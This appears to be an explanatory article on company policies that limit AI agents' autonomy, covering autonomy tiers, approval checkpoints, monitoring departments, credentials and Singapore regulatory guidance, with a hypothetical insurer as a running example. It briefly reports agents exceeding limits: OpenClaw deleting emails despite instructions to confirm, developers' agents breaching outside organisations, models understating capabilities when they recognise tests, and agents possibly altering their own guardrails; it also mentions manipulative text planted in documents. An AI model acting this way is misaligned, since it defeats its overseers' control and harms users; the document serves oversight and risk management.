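# Company policies that limit AI autonomy and the departments that enforce them

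## What the policy contains and why firms write one

A company policy on AI autonomy sets out in writing what a firm's AI agents may do on their own, and who in the firm monitors and can stop them. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal. Firms use agents to handle staff requests for IT help, serve customers, write software and prepare payments, and someone has to decide how much of each job the agent may finish alone. The team that enforces these limits may be an AI governance office, an AI risk team or a desk within information security. "Monitoring department" is a general term for all of them.

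### Agents, chatbots and ordinary automation

There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for firms from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, acknowledges this and works from common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses a sharper test, under which a system is an agent only if it runs a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and plans again. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back.

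A plain chatbot takes a question and returns text, and a mistake in that text usually causes harm only when somebody believes it or acts on it. An agent with access to a customer database or a payment system can act on its own mistake. The two may look identical in a chat window, so a firm has to check which tools the system can use.

The boundary between agents and ordinary automation is less clear. A script for resetting passwords follows the same steps every time, and a programmer can read the code to learn what it will do. An agent with the same job works out its own steps, which may differ between two identical requests. But Reid and colleagues point out that rule-based automation can also have a loop, as chess engines and self-driving cars do. In their view, newer agents differ because they have general-purpose capability. IMDA adds that most agents in companies are hybrids, which follow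 fixed rules for part of the work and leave the rest to the model's discretion. A policy that applies only to "fully autonomous AI" would therefore miss most of what a firm runs, so it is more useful to ask whether a model chooses any of the actions.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates two properties that people often confuse when they call an agent powerful. One is the agent's action-space, the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Some agents can reach only a sandbox, where they cannot affect any other system. Others can reach the firm's internal systems or outside services. Within each system, an agent may have permission only to read data, or also to write and change it.

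Autonomy is how far an agent decides how to act without a person's instruction or approval. It depends partly on the agent's instructions, since an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has fewer choices than one told to use its judgement. It also depends on how closely people oversee the agent. IMDA's scale runs from a person approving every action to a person only observing and perhaps auditing the work afterwards. Between these, the agent waits for approval at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as deleting a database.

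IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent.

| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller action-space | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach outside systems |
| Larger action-space | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

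A firm can limit what an agent is able to do without limiting how independently it works, or the reverse. Suppose an agent has write access and a web connection and works without approval. If the firm removes the write access and the web connection, the agent can still investigate a fault in any order it chooses, but it can no longer change anything. If the firm instead keeps every tool in place and requires approval at each step, the agent can still do everything it could before, but it can't do any of it unattended.

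When a firm withdraws a permission, the agent can no longer do the work that needed it. Requiring approvals takes staff time and protects the firm only as well as the reviewer judges the requests. Withdrawing a permission is also more dependable than a written instruction, because an agent cannot use a tool that its credentials do not open, regardless of the model's output. Action-space is hard to define for a computer-use agent, which works a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Such an agent can do more or less anything a person could do at that computer, so a firm that wants to narrow its action-space has to limit the accounts and sites it can reach.

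### Why firms write such policies

IMDA notes that agents make decisions so quickly that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. It adds that people who must approve every action grow tired of alerts and start to trust the agent too readily.

A hypothetical insurer runs a help-desk agent that handles password and access requests, a claims-payment agent that checks claims and pays customers, and a coding agent that changes the insurer's own software. If the three agents together take 12,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the reviews take 200 hours a day, which would occupy 25 people working eight hours without a break. The insurer could hire them, but it would lose much of the benefit of using agents, and reviewers would pay little attention to routine requests after seeing thousands of them. The insurer therefore has to choose which actions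 a person should review, and it records that choice in the policy.

All three agents have real counterparts among IMDA's case studies. Dayos, an enterprise automation company in Singapore, passes every internal IT request through an agent, which resolves it or routes it to a person. Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. IMDA compiled the case studies with the companies, so they are better evidence of how firms arrange the work than of how much harm the arrangements prevented.

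An agent's error can also spread to later steps. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps reorder far too much or too little stock because of it. At the insurer, the coding agent might introduce a fault into the rule that calculates the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays. The claims-payment agent would then apply the faulty rule to every claim it handled. Each payment would look normal, and neither agent would have exceeded its permissions. A firm that sets limits for each agent separately can miss this, so the policy also has to cover the connections between agents. Reid and colleagues warn that when a supplier's or customer's agents are involved, some failures arise from the interaction itself and are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

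IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Financial regulators have begun to take a similar approach. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk management that apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later. Cyber security agencies from five countries had already published joint guidance in May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

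AI developers face the same problem with their own agents. OpenAI says its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### The parts of a complete policy

No single standard sets the contents, but a policy that a department can enforce needs eight parts: scope, autonomy tiers, limits, approval checkpoints, a responsible department, a stop procedure, exceptions and review.

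The scope lists the systems and people that the policy covers. It should include agents inside purchased software, because they are easy to overlook. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, by default confines the agents in its suppliers' products to those suppliers' own platforms. The scope should also include unapproved agents, which staff use without the firm having registered or assessed them. Otherwise, an employee could avoid the policy by not registering an agent.

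An autonomy tier is a group of uses that the policy gives the same degree of autonomy and the same safeguards. One agent can have uses in several tiers. For example, the insurer's help-desk agent might be allowed to reset passwords on its own but not to grant administrator rights. To sort uses into tiers, a firm can use IMDA's list of risk factors, which includes how reversible an action is and the agent's access to sensitive data.

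Limits specify what an agent at each tier cannot or must not do. Software or credentials enforce a system-level limit outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. A prompt-layer instruction is a rule given to the model in words, which the model may misread, lose track of or fail to follow. A policy should record which type each limit is. "The claims agent does not pay above its ceiling" could describe either, and a reader who cannot tell which will probably assume the limit is system-level.

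An approval checkpoint makes an agent wait for a person's consent. IMDA suggests placing checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. The policy also has to specify what happens when nobody answers. IMDA advises denying the action by default, which for the insurer means a claim waits over the weekend.

The policy then names the responsible department and its powers, and sets out a stop procedure, the technical and human steps staff follow to halt an agent and take over its work. Firms may neglect the need for staff to take over. IMDA warns that people who hand a process to agents can lose the ability to do it by hand, and an insurer will hesitate to switch off its claims agent if its staff no longer know how to pay a claim.

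Exceptions are recorded permissions to depart from the policy, each with a named approver and an end date. Some will be reasonable, as when a storm brings in so many claims that the insurer wants to raise the payment agent's ceiling for two weeks. The end date matters because nobody has a pressing reason to lower the ceiling once the claims are paid. Tencent applies the same idea on a small scale in CodeBuddy, where permission to edit files lapses at the end of the working session.

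A yearly review will not be enough to keep the policy up to date, because the agent can change between reviews. IMDA recommends that firms define triggers for a new review, including a new model version, a change to a tool, a fall in performance and a new legal requirement. It suggests a light check for a small change to a prompt's wording, but a full review when a firm changes the model or the agent's autonomy.

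### Monitoring and enforcement

Monitoring lets a firm see a breach, while enforcement lets it stop the breach or block the action beforehand. A firm can have a good deal of monitoring and almost no enforcement. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, because a department with detailed logs and many dashboards looks as if it is in control.

The insurer can estimate the cost of the gap. Spread evenly over the day, 12,000 actions come to 500 an hour. If the department notices at once that the agents are working from corrupted customer records, but needs four hours to find a manager with the authority to suspend them, the agents take another 2,000 actions that the department can see but can't stop.

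Monitoring alone is sometimes enough. Dayos lets its agent close routine tickets without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a sample afterwards, which is defensible because the firm can undo every such action. The same arrangement would suit the insurer's password resets but not its claims payments, because the money may be gone by the time of the audit. MSD requires technical measures beyond monitoring for its most autonomous agents. It is building a layer that enforces policy while agents run, and it will not enable those levels of autonomy until the layer is in place. Enforcement without monitoring can leave problems unnoticed. A payment ceiling may block an agent forty times in a night, and nobody will ask why it kept trying if nobody reads the record. Terminal 3's payroll system therefore blocks out-of-scope actions and logs them.

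Who monitors AI agents and who can stop them depends partly on where the department sits in the firm. Risk managers usually describe this with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains and, according to its *Statements of Position*, last revised in July 2026. As Mims (2026) summarizes it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, management and operational staff own the risks of what they run (the first line), specialist risk functions advise, monitor and challenge them (the second), and internal audit gives independent assurance on the whole (the third). The insurer's claims managers would be in the first line and its monitoring department most naturally in the second, but the fit is loose. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk expert Norman Marks objects that the new definition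 of the second line is so broad that it no longer makes clear who belongs there. His example is information security, which both operates controls and advises on them. A monitoring department that can switch off agents also does both. In the previous version of the model, the IIA also held that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. Calling the department "second line" therefore leaves open whether it may stop the claims-payment agent when the claims director objects, and the firm has to settle that in the policy itself.

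## Deciding how much autonomy each use may have

A firm can set limits only on the agents it knows about, so it starts with a register of the AI systems in use, what each is for and who is responsible for it. It then judges how much harm each use could do and how likely that harm is, and assigns the use to an autonomy tier.

### The inventory

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects financial firms to keep an inventory under its October 2026 guidelines. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that the inventory should include details such as the approved modes of use, the training data and the people accountable. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* gives the longer list from MAS's November 2025 draft: purpose, scope, model type, data, dependencies, life cycle stage,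 risk rating, validation status, roles and links to documents.

For an agent, a firm should also record the agent's tools and credentials, the other agents it exchanges data with, its tier and the date of its last review. The hypothetical insurer would write a separate entry for each use of an agent, so its help-desk agent would have one entry for password resets and another for access to customer records.

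Each entry needs a named owner with enough authority to end the use. For the claims-payment agent, the head of claims is a better choice than the engineer who built it, because the head benefits from the agent's speed and would have to explain a wrong payment to a customer. When an owner leaves the firm, a successor should take over the entry at once so that the agent doesn't keep running with nobody responsible for it.

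Staff also start agents without telling anyone. IMDA calls the wider problem agent sprawl, in which agents multiply without central management and the firm loses track of where they came from. This can easily happen with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes OpenClaw and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work device can give it access to the firm's files without filling in a form. IMDA warns that OpenClaw's developers launched it with limited security controls, and advises against installing it on work devices that hold sensitive data.

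A firm that waits for staff to register their agents will therefore miss some. MAS's draft called for a consistent process for identifying AI across the business, with a designated control function as one of the owners of that process. The function can check expense claims for subscriptions to AI services, network logs for traffic to the companies that run the models, and email and chat systems for outside applications that staff have connected to their accounts. It can also check suppliers' release notes, since an update can add an agent to software the firm already owns. None of these methods will find an agent that an employee runs on a personal phone with a personal account, so the function also has to ask staff. They are more likely to answer honestly if they can register an agent without punishment and get a decision within days.

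### What MAS expects of financial firms

Once a firm has listed its AI uses, MAS expects it to assess the risk of each one, including how much autonomy the AI has. The draft grouped the considerations under impact, complexity and reliance, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), and autonomy comes under reliance. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* explains that some systems only support human decisions while others work with significant autonomy, and that more reliance means stronger controls. A firm can therefore give the same model a low risk rating where a claims handler reads its advice and a higher one where the model pays the claim.

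The final guidelines allow lighter treatment where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm to the firm, its customers or others. The Straits Times reports that basic policies, such as a restriction on entering confidential or client information, are enough for uses like drafting and proofreading emails, summarising notes of internal meetings and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls because a mistake or bias may unfairly deny someone a financial product. An agent that refuses claims raises much the same concern. Drafting emails is low-risk only while a person decides whether to send them. If the firm later lets the tool send them itself, that new use needs its own assessment.

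The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight by the board and senior management, the inventory and the risk assessment. Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over the whole life of a system, including testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management, and the staff and technology needed to run them. A firm that does only the minimum by each date could spend a year knowing which of its agents are dangerous before it is expected to control them. If an agent can already pay customers, the firm should have those controls in place before the second date.

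In July 2026, MAS published a proposal, the SAFR framework, on what agents are authorised to do and how firms check their actions before execution. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that SAFR is not regulatory guidance. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agents. For now, a firm that has to rate autonomy will probably need to borrow a scale or write one.

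### Three scales of autonomy

Three published autonomy scales are broadly similar. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels named after the user's role, from operator to observer. IMDA's four degrees of human involvement are close to these levels, and IMDA cites the paper. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, defines five Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, for the firm's own reviews. It also summarises the five user roles, but the levels correspond only roughly.

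| What the person does | User roles | IMDA | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts or approves every step | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A1 ("hands on"): the agent does one bounded task when a person calls it. A2 ("instructions on"): the agent only advises |
| Shares the work and can take over | Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | A3 ("eyes on") |
| Gives advice while the agent plans and does most of the work | Consultant | No separate degree | A3 |
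| Approves only the most consequential actions | Approver | Agent operates, human approves | A3 or A4, depending on what the agent does without approval |
| Watches, and steps in only in an emergency | Observer | Agent operates, human observes | Usually A4 ("mind on") or A5 ("mind off"); A3 if the actions are reversible |

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between two low levels of autonomy, A1 and A2, that the other two scales do not separate. An agent at A1 carries out a single task on request, and the person who asked can correct a mistake directly. An agent at A2 only gives advice, but that advice can make human decisions worse without anyone noticing. For example, if a claims handler accepts an agent's wrong recommendation to refuse a claim, the handler has made the decision, but the error began with the agent.

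The scales differ most over an agent that asks for approval only sometimes. Suppose the insurer's claims agent needs consent to pay more than £500 (an assumed figure) and pays smaller claims alone. This fits IMDA's third degree, where a payment above a set amount is one of the examples. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, actions that nobody approves must also be reversible at A3, or have some mechanism that limits the damage. If the small payments are final once they leave the bank, and nothing limits the loss, the agent is working at A4. Someone who used only IMDA's scale might think the arrangement more cautious than it is.

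The help-desk agent, by contrast, resets passwords without approval, which puts it at the most autonomous end of IMDA's scale. On the other scale it reaches only A3, as long as someone supervises its work and can undo a reset.

Above A3, people focus on the agent's design rather than its steps. At A4 they set the goal and constraints beforehand and remain available for exceptions, so failures usually come from a badly specified goal. At A5 they write only the policy, and the agent makes operational decisions under it. The authors expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. Their scale is better than the other two for sorting uses into tiers because it accounts for whether an action can be undone. The user roles and IMDA's degrees are easier to turn into instructions for reviewers.

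### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng and colleagues pair their scale with a second one, C1 to C5, for capability. C1 systems recognise patterns, and C2 systems give advice. C3 systems complete tasks that a person has defined, C4 systems plan and finish open-ended work from a goal, and C5 systems could run an entire operation. Each capability level sets the highest permission that makes sense, so a C3 system can have A3 at most.

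One objection to rating capability and permission on a single scale, as schemes modelled on the levels for self-driving cars often do, is that every more capable model then appears to justify more autonomy. An employee may be able to do a task alone and still have to ask first, because the firm does not want to risk an unapproved mistake. With separate scales, a new model can move from C3 to C4 in capability while its permission stays at A2 until someone decides to change it and signs for that decision.

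Reviewers first rate the capability of the whole system, because a group of agents can do more than any of them can alone. One ExxonMobil system, which finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors, consists of specialised agents, each rated C3. A supervising agent passes work between them, from detection to diagnosis to repair, which raises the system to C4. Reviewers then look for a permitted autonomy level at which the risk is acceptable, with A1 as the last resort. If the risk is too high even at A1, the firm should redesign the application before deploying it.

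ExxonMobil runs that system at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person approves the consequential actions. The second system helps engineers who work on oil and gas wells and have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. It could work at A3, but the firm holds it at A2, where it only advises. Engineers can check a repaired data gap against the original records and reverse the repair, but they have no such independent check on the advice about wells, and they can't undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is in the well.

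Zheng and colleagues describe their own employer's systems and give no error rates from before or after the decisions. Their cases show that a large firm can apply the method, but not that it prevents harm. In the first case, they call the repairs reversible but warn that a bad one can lower data quality silently. Nobody will reverse a bad repair until someone notices the fault, so reviewers should ask how soon that would happen as well as whether the repair can be reversed.

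### Scoring the risk of a use

IMDA lists risk factors that affect either the impact of a failure or its likelihood, but it does not claim that the list is complete.

Impact depends first on the domain, because an error in a payment matters more than one in a meeting summary. It also depends on how many business processes rely on the agent and how critical they are. Access to sensitive data adds to the impact, especially if the agent has a memory that keeps the data from one session to the next. Access to outside systems adds to it too, because the agent may leak data to them or overload them with requests. An agent that can write to a database can do more damage than one that only reads it, and a wide choice of tools is riskier than a few fixed ones. Finally, impact depends on whether the firm can reverse the action. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but nobody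 can recall an email to a customer, and some actions, such as agreeing to a contract of sale, create obligations.

Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the complexity of the system, particularly where several agents hand work to each other. It also rises when an outside party supplies the agent and the firm can see little of how it works. Access to outside systems raises it too, because an agent that reads the open web may come across text written to manipulate it. The insurer's claims agent has the same exposure even without web access, because customers send it documents. IMDA recommends mapping how such untrusted data moves through the system, a method it calls taint tracing. The insurer's map would show a customer's PDF moving from the claims inbox to the agent that can release money.

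The firm assesses risk to decide how much autonomy to allow, but IMDA lists autonomy as a cause of risk. To avoid circular reasoning, the assessors can propose a level of autonomy, score the use as if it already ran at that level, and try a lower level if the result is unacceptable. They should also consider not using an agent, since IMDA notes that fixed, rule-based workflows serve some uses better. For example, if the insurer's excess on a given policy is always £250, an ordinary program can subtract it.

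The list has no weights, and adding up scores can mislead, because a use with five low risk scores and one very high one might still have an acceptable average. A ceiling prevents this by keeping a use out of the most autonomous tier, whatever its other scores, if a single failure could do serious harm that the firm cannot reverse.

### The tiers at Dayos

Dayos, the automation company mentioned earlier, used a shorter method for its own IT requests. It replaced its ServiceNow ticketing system with an agent built on Hero, the agent platform it sells. The change took 45 days and, by the company's account in IMDA, saves $121,000 a year in licences. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

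Tier 1 handles 60 per cent of tickets, including password resets, access requests and questions about job status. The agent proposes solutions, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms or objects to each one until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a designated reviewer checks a cross-section in biweekly audits.

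Another 30 per cent of tickets go to Tier 2. These involve moderate harm that staff can only partly undo, such as a wrong change to the chart of accounts or to how two systems exchange data. The agent reads logs, queries the connected systems and writes up a probable cause and a proposed fix, but a qualified engineer must approve the fix before it is applied.

The remaining 10 per cent are in Tier 3, which the agent does not handle. They include software releases to live systems, security changes and permission changes.

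Dayos is describing its own product, and the case includes no figures for wrong resolutions or for errors that the audits found. The case is good evidence that a firm can sort its tickets this way, but it gives little indication of how safe the result is. The third question is still worth copying, because a firm that promises human review of each step can't deliver it if nobody could keep up.

The boundary between access requests, which are in Tier 1, and permission changes, which are in Tier 3, looks hard to maintain because granting access often means changing a permission. Dayos presumably separates routine requests from sensitive ones, but a firm that copies the scheme has to write that distinction down. This is more important because the agent itself judges each ticket's urgency and complexity. If it mistakes a sensitive request for a routine one, the ticket may go to the tier with the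 least supervision. Auditors should therefore sample tickets for wrong classification as well as wrong answers.

### Sorting the insurer's agents

The insurer can use three similar tiers. In Tier 1 the agent acts alone and staff check samples of its work, in Tier 2 it acts after a person approves, and in Tier 3 it does not act.

| Use | Main reason | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Help-desk agent resets an ordinary employee's password | Limited harm; staff can lock or reset the account | 1 |
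| Help-desk agent gives an employee access to customer records | Sensitive data | 2 |
| Help-desk agent grants administrator rights | One mistake could open every system | 3 |
| Claims-payment agent refuses a claim | A wrong refusal denies a customer money | 2 |
| Claims-payment agent pays more than £500 | Large payments that are hard to recover | 2 |
| Coding agent writes and tests code in a sandbox | Cannot affect other systems | 1 |
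| Coding agent puts new code into the live claims system | A fault would reach every claim | 3 |

Payments below £500 could belong in Tier 1, because each is small, or in Tier 2, because the insurer may never get the money back. Suppose the agent handles 400 claims a day, of which 240 are below £500 and average £200 (all assumed figures). A fault in the excess rule makes it overpay each of these by a fifth, or £40 on average. No single payment looks alarming, but the overpayments total £9,600 a day. If an auditor checks a sample only every two weeks, the insurer loses £96,000 over ten working days before anyone sees the problem.

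Reviewing all 240 payments would avoid that loss but use up much of the time the agent saves. It takes less time to hold small payments overnight and have a claims handler check a sample each afternoon, so that staff can still cancel that day's payments if they find a fault. The use can go into Tier 1 if the insurer adopts both the delay and the daily check; otherwise it belongs in Tier 2. The policy should record the two conditions beside the tier, or someone who wants faster payments may remove the delay without realising that the tier depended on it. The insurer can decide separately whether to enforce the conditions through software or a written instruction.

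The coding agent could introduce such a fault, so the two agents' inventory entries should refer to each other. For the same reason, a reviewer who approves a change to the excess rule should know that an agent will apply it 240 times before the next day.

### Changes that reopen a decision

A tier decision lapses when the facts behind it change. The department can use the risk factors to decide which changes count. If a change would alter the answer to any risk factor, the owner reports it and the department reviews the tier.

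A new model version nearly always qualifies. It may enable the agent to do more, and it may make different mistakes from the old one, so past results become a weaker guide. A supplier can replace the model behind a purchased product at a time the insurer did not choose. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice, and the department should rerun its tests when it receives that notice. If a supplier refuses to give notice or explain a change, the insurer can turn to MAS's guidelines. The Business Times reports that, under these guidelines, a financial firm should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside AI service whose risks it cannot bring within its risk appetite.

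New tools change what the agent can do. If the insurer gives the claims agent an email account so that it can request missing documents, the agent can also send customer data outside the firm, and it can't recall a message sent to the wrong person. A new source of data may matter just as much, even if the agent gains no new powers. Medical reports would give it sensitive data that it could leak. Photographs and invoices uploaded by repair shops would expose it to material from people the insurer doesn't know.

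A new connection between agents is easy to miss because neither agent has changed. IMDA warns that testing agents separately cannot predict all of their behaviour when they work together. If the help-desk agent starts to take requests from the coding agent, the department should assess the pair as a new system. A large rise in volume should also prompt a review. When the insurer placed small claims in Tier 1, it accepted a daily loss of up to £9,600. A storm that brings five times as many claims would raise the possible daily loss to £48,000.

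Some changes, such as removing a tool or lowering a payment ceiling, need only a note in the inventory. They reduce risk, and a full review would discourage people from making them. Zheng and colleagues add that a firm can move a system down from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability, because the system itself has not changed.

### Whether a good record should earn more autonomy

Once an agent has worked well for some months, its owner will ask for fewer required approvals. One answer is that agents should earn autonomy by proving reliable, as new employees do. The other is that some uses should have a fixed cap on autonomy, however reliable the agent has been.

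Zheng and colleagues support giving a system more autonomy over time, within the limit set by its capability. A firm can start a C4 system at A2, then move it to A3 after gaining confidence and improving its means of reversing mistakes. Dayos plans something similar for parts of its Tier 3. It will reconsider automating specific actions as safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection improve and are shown to work in real environments. Both plans justify the change partly by a clean record and partly by the firm's improved ability to catch or undo errors.

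The case for promoting an agent to greater autonomy is that records from real work are better evidence than a guess made before deployment. These records also have an advantage over laboratory tests, because a model may recognize a test and understate its harmful capabilities. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when this happens. A firm that never promotes an agent also keeps paying people to approve proposals that are almost always right, which makes them less attentive.

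A longer record without serious errors is stronger evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent makes n independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Suppose the insurer wants the claims agent to pay claims of up to £2,000 alone, and it receives 100 claims a day between £500 and £2,000 (assumed figures again). The agent proposes a payment for each, and a claims handler approves or corrects it. After 30 working days and 3,000 proposals without a serious error, the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even at that rate, the agent would make one bad payment every ten working days and lose at most £2,000 each time, which the insurer could reasonably accept.

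The insurer has to count the proposals as they stood before the handlers corrected them, because it is about to remove the handlers. The right figure is the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, provided the reviewers were paying attention. The record must also come from comparable claims. A perfect history below £500 is weak evidence of how the agent will handle claims of £2,000, where the documents are longer and fraud pays better. The formula also assumes that future claims will resemble past ones, which may stop being true once dishonest customers learn that no person reads a claim below the ceiling.

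The same arithmetic supports a cap on administrator rights. One wrong grant could expose every customer's records, so the insurer might tolerate no more than one error in 100,000. To show that the agent meets this standard, it would need about 300,000 decisions without an error. At 20 requests a day and 250 working days a year, that would take 60 years, and the model would change many times in that period, so the insurer could not collect a long enough record. In other uses, the record is unreliable at any length because nobody can tell which decisions were correct. ExxonMobil's advice on wells is close to this, since the engineers have no independent standard to check it against.

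A defender of earned autonomy can fairly object to a standard of near-perfection, since no employee has made 300,000 clean decisions either and firms still let people grant administrator rights. But a firm has long experience of how employees go wrong, and it spreads these decisions over several people, who are unlikely to share the same weakness. One agent would handle every request, so a way of deceiving it that worked once would probably work again. Zheng and colleagues also argue that a firm should not allow an agent more autonomy than the firm is prepared to answer for. Even if the agent has a good record, the firm still has to explain any failure to its customers.

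The argument for a cap is therefore strong where one failure could do severe, irreversible harm, and weak elsewhere. A firm can sometimes change the facts behind that argument, as the overnight hold on small payments showed. If the insurer found a way to make administrator rights expire within minutes and confine them to a single system, the cap would be worth reconsidering because the worst outcome would be less harmful, not because the agent had behaved well for months.

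Where the insurer allows promotion, it should make demotion easier. Moving the £2,000 claims to Tier 1 might take 3,000 clean proposals and the signatures of the owner and the monitoring department. One serious error should send them back to Tier 2 the same day, while staff find out whether it was bad luck or the first sign of a fault.

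## Turning written limits into limits that hold

A payment limit in a policy document has no effect until someone builds it into the systems the agent uses. An engineer can add the limit to the agent's instructions or change permissions so that payments over the limit fail. Adding an instruction may take minutes, while changing permissions may take weeks, so a firm in a hurry may only add the instruction.

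### An instruction that failed

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, let the open-source agent OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". She had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, then gave it her whole inbox, which was too large for the instructions she had used in the trial.

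Ahmed also refers to "compaction effects". A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it condenses the record of its work when that record grows too long. The shorter version may leave out a rule from the start of the session.

Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the same post and describes screenshots of Yue ordering the agent to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference that it had deleted the entire inbox. All these accounts come from Yue's own posts. If OpenClaw's credentials had let it read and label messages but not delete them, it could not have deleted her emails even if the instruction was lost.

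*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block it. The hypothetical insurer's claims agent handles 160 claims above £500 a day, and the policy requires it to refer each one to a person. If this rule exists only as an instruction and the agent follows it 99.5 per cent of the time (an assumed figure), the agent will pay about four of these claims a week without approval. If the payment system rejects any transfer above £500 that lacks an approval, it will stop those payments even when the agent ignores the instruction.

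In one of IMDA's cases, a trial by Google and three Singapore government bodies, an agent misjudged what a task required. It filled in applications for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it left out personal details that the applications did not need. It included them in a significant number of cases. Its recorded reasoning showed that it had sometimes judged the details relevant or presumed that it must pass on everything it received.

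IMDA therefore prefers system-level limits, especially for higher-risk actions. It adds that written instructions tend to vary between users, and that building a required sequence of steps into the workflow is more robust than telling the agent to follow it. Some rules are too vague to build into the system. For example, no permission setting can make an agent write considerately to a bereaved customer, and harmful content takes so many forms that a second model may detect it better than a fixed rule can. Where a firm must rely on such limits, IMDA advises adding more monitoring or human review.

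Many agents also have guardrails, which are checks that run as part of the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues do not count these as enforcement, because the firm cannot audit or update them separately from the agent, and an agent that can write code might alter them.

### Identities and credentials

If the insurer's claims agent logs in with a claims handler's account, the payment system applies the handler's limits to the agent and records the handler's name beside payments the handler never saw. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should also show whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. With separate identities, the insurer can suspend one agent without locking out its staff.

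Separate identities take administrative work, and the available tools do not fully support them. Most login systems are designed for a single individual. According to IMDA, they do not work well for an agent that serves several people with different permissions, or one that starts other agents and delegates work to them.

An agent's credentials determine which systems and data it can open. IMDA advises firms to apply least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. Credentials should expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. A person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. Narrow credentials reduce the damage from mistakes, and short-lived ones prevent forgotten permissions from remaining usable.

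Terminal 3, the data-privacy company whose agent runs its payroll, issues a new credential for every monthly run. The human resources director uses it to specify which employee records the agent can access, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. A secure hardware environment compares each action with the credential before the action takes effect. Salaries and bank details stay inside that environment, and the agent receives only reference codes, so it cannot leak salaries or bank details.

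This arrangement depends on someone issuing the credential on time and choosing a sensible ceiling. Terminal 3 sets the ceiling at total base salary plus a buffer. If base salaries totalled £1 million, for example, a 5 per cent buffer would let through overpayments of up to £50,000, while a 1 per cent buffer might block the whole payroll in a month with a lot of overtime.

### Read-only access, tool lists and test systems

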